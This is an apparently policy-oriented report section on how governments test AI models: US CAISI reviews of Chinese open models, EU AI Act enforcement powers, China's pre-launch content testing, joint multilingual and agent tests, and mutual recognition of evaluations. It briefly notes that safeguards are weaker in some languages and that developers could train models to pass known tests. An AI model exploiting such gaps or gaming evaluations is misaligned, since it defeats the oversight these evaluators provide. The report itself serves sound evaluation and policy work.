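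Kimi K3 also took over the simulated company network in The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It did worse than the best American models, but anyone who downloads it gets that ability without filters or monitoring. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that is protected by a closed model's safeguards today may be free to download in about half a year.

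#### Safety testing or industrial rivalry?

Critics could say that CAISI's work on Chinese models mixes safety testing with trade policy. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that CAISI's 2025 study called these models "adversary AI". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the study by saying "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The study also covered prices and download counts, which have little to do with whether a model is safe.

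Some comparisons of safeguards also favour American products. In the GLM-5.2 study, the closed American models kept their outside filters, while the Chinese models had none because people who host them would normally run them without filters. This comparison is useful to a buyer, but it sets a complete product against a bare model. A comparison with American open-weight models would be fairer to the Chinese developers.

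The measurements look sounder than the way officials presented them. Outsiders can download the same models and repeat the public benchmarks, and CAISI reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check its set-up. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which did not suit the secretary's message. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model.

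Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the opposite complaint in a letter to Lutnick, writing that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In a November 2025 evaluation, CAISI had called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese. The administration's reported June ban on publishing evaluations evidently did not cover all work on Chinese models, since two such reports came out in July. CAISI could answer both complaints by publishing the same set of tests for American and Chinese models, whatever the results.

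### The European Union's compulsory rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", and developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from the duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts the EU's public criteria with the classified threshold in the American order.

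The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows it to evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts.

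The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is much stronger access than CAISI and UK AISI get by agreement. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test and train a model to pass it. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

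The EU AI Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, but the Commission can order a developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, about four times the most it would owe for a full year of violations under the Great American AI Act draft.

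#### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models, not the products built on them, but developers' risk assessments should take the surrounding software into account.

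A developer can skip the external evaluation if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could exempt many developers while evaluators are so scarce. It was also unclear who would count as suitable. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, planned for mid-July, only weeks before enforcement began.

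#### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Some requests asked about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and others about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These requests are the only publicly known enforcement against model developers so far, so nobody has yet seen how the AI Office would run its own evaluation.

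Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement"; Gao, 2026). This is a weakness, because strong investigative powers are of limited use if officials learn of a problem only when the developer chooses to announce it.

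### China's filing and testing rules

China tests public AI services before they launch, mainly for the content of their answers. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to file a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The company assesses the service itself or hires an outside firm, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there put their own questions to the model before the national office completes the filing. By the end of 2024, the regulator had completed 302 filings.

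A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment and lists 31 risks under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

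The numerical limits make it much clearer whether a service has passed than a requirement for "adequate" safeguards would, and the limit on needless refusals would make sense in other countries too. But much of the test enforces political censorship, and the 31 risks have little to do with whether a model could build a weapon or escape its developer's control. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to protect someone abroad who downloads the weights.

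Other Chinese bodies test for different dangers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy's 2026 plans include a test of how autonomously models can write code. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has also begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

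China may itself limit the release of open models. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on several AI technologies and required companies to register some exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. If publishing weights counts, the rules could restrict open release more than any U.S. government test, though for reasons of trade and national advantage as much as safety.

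### The international network of institutes

Ten governments and their testing bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network's name no longer includes the word "safety", and neither do the names of the British and American institutes.

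Its members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its use of several languages. They found that small differences in method, and even in where they hosted the model, could change the results.

In the second exercise, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, so a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language. The institutes also compared AI graders with human reviewers and found that the graders' reliability varied, so automatic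 marking still needed human checks.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the tests of hacking. The members focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, which was reasonable given how new the methods were. The institutes have therefore learned more from the exercises about measurement than about how dangerous any particular model is.

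### Accepting another country's test

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test instead of repeating it. The United States and the EU already do this for many inspections of drug factories, after years of checking each other's inspectors. In 2024, Anthropic named such agreements as an aim of its testing regime. If three governments each wanted a developer to spend 30 days on the same biology tests before release, recognition would avoid up to 60 days of delay or, if the tests ran at the same time, two sets of meetings and security checks. It would also save scarce testers' time.

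The governments would first have to agree on several things:

- **The version of the model.** CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because Z.ai appeared to serve that form to its own users. Another institute might choose the full version, or one with its refusals removed.
- **The effort put into the test.** GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also gets lower scores than other evaluators on a well-known programming benchmark, probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets.
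- **The tester.** Each country would need to trust the other's rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, which the EU was still working out in the summer of 2026.
- **The evidence.** A government cannot sensibly rely on a report that it may not read, so the countries would need a way to share secret results.

Even a single institute can get different scores for the same model. CAISI's own July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, and its joint report with UK AISI two weeks later gave 24.4%. A three-point gap rarely matters, but it would if a law set the limit at 23%.

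Governments could agree on measurements without agreeing on how much risk to accept. The EU might accept CAISI's score on a hacking test and still set a stricter limit than the United States. It would also have to run its own tests for harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which its rules cover and CAISI's tests mostly do not. An agreement with China would be harder because China's compulsory tests measure very different things.

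Recognition could also encourage developers to have their models tested in the most lenient country, so the institutes would still need to check one another's tests. It would be easiest to start with open-weight models, because every institute can download the same weights and check the others' results without asking the developer for access.
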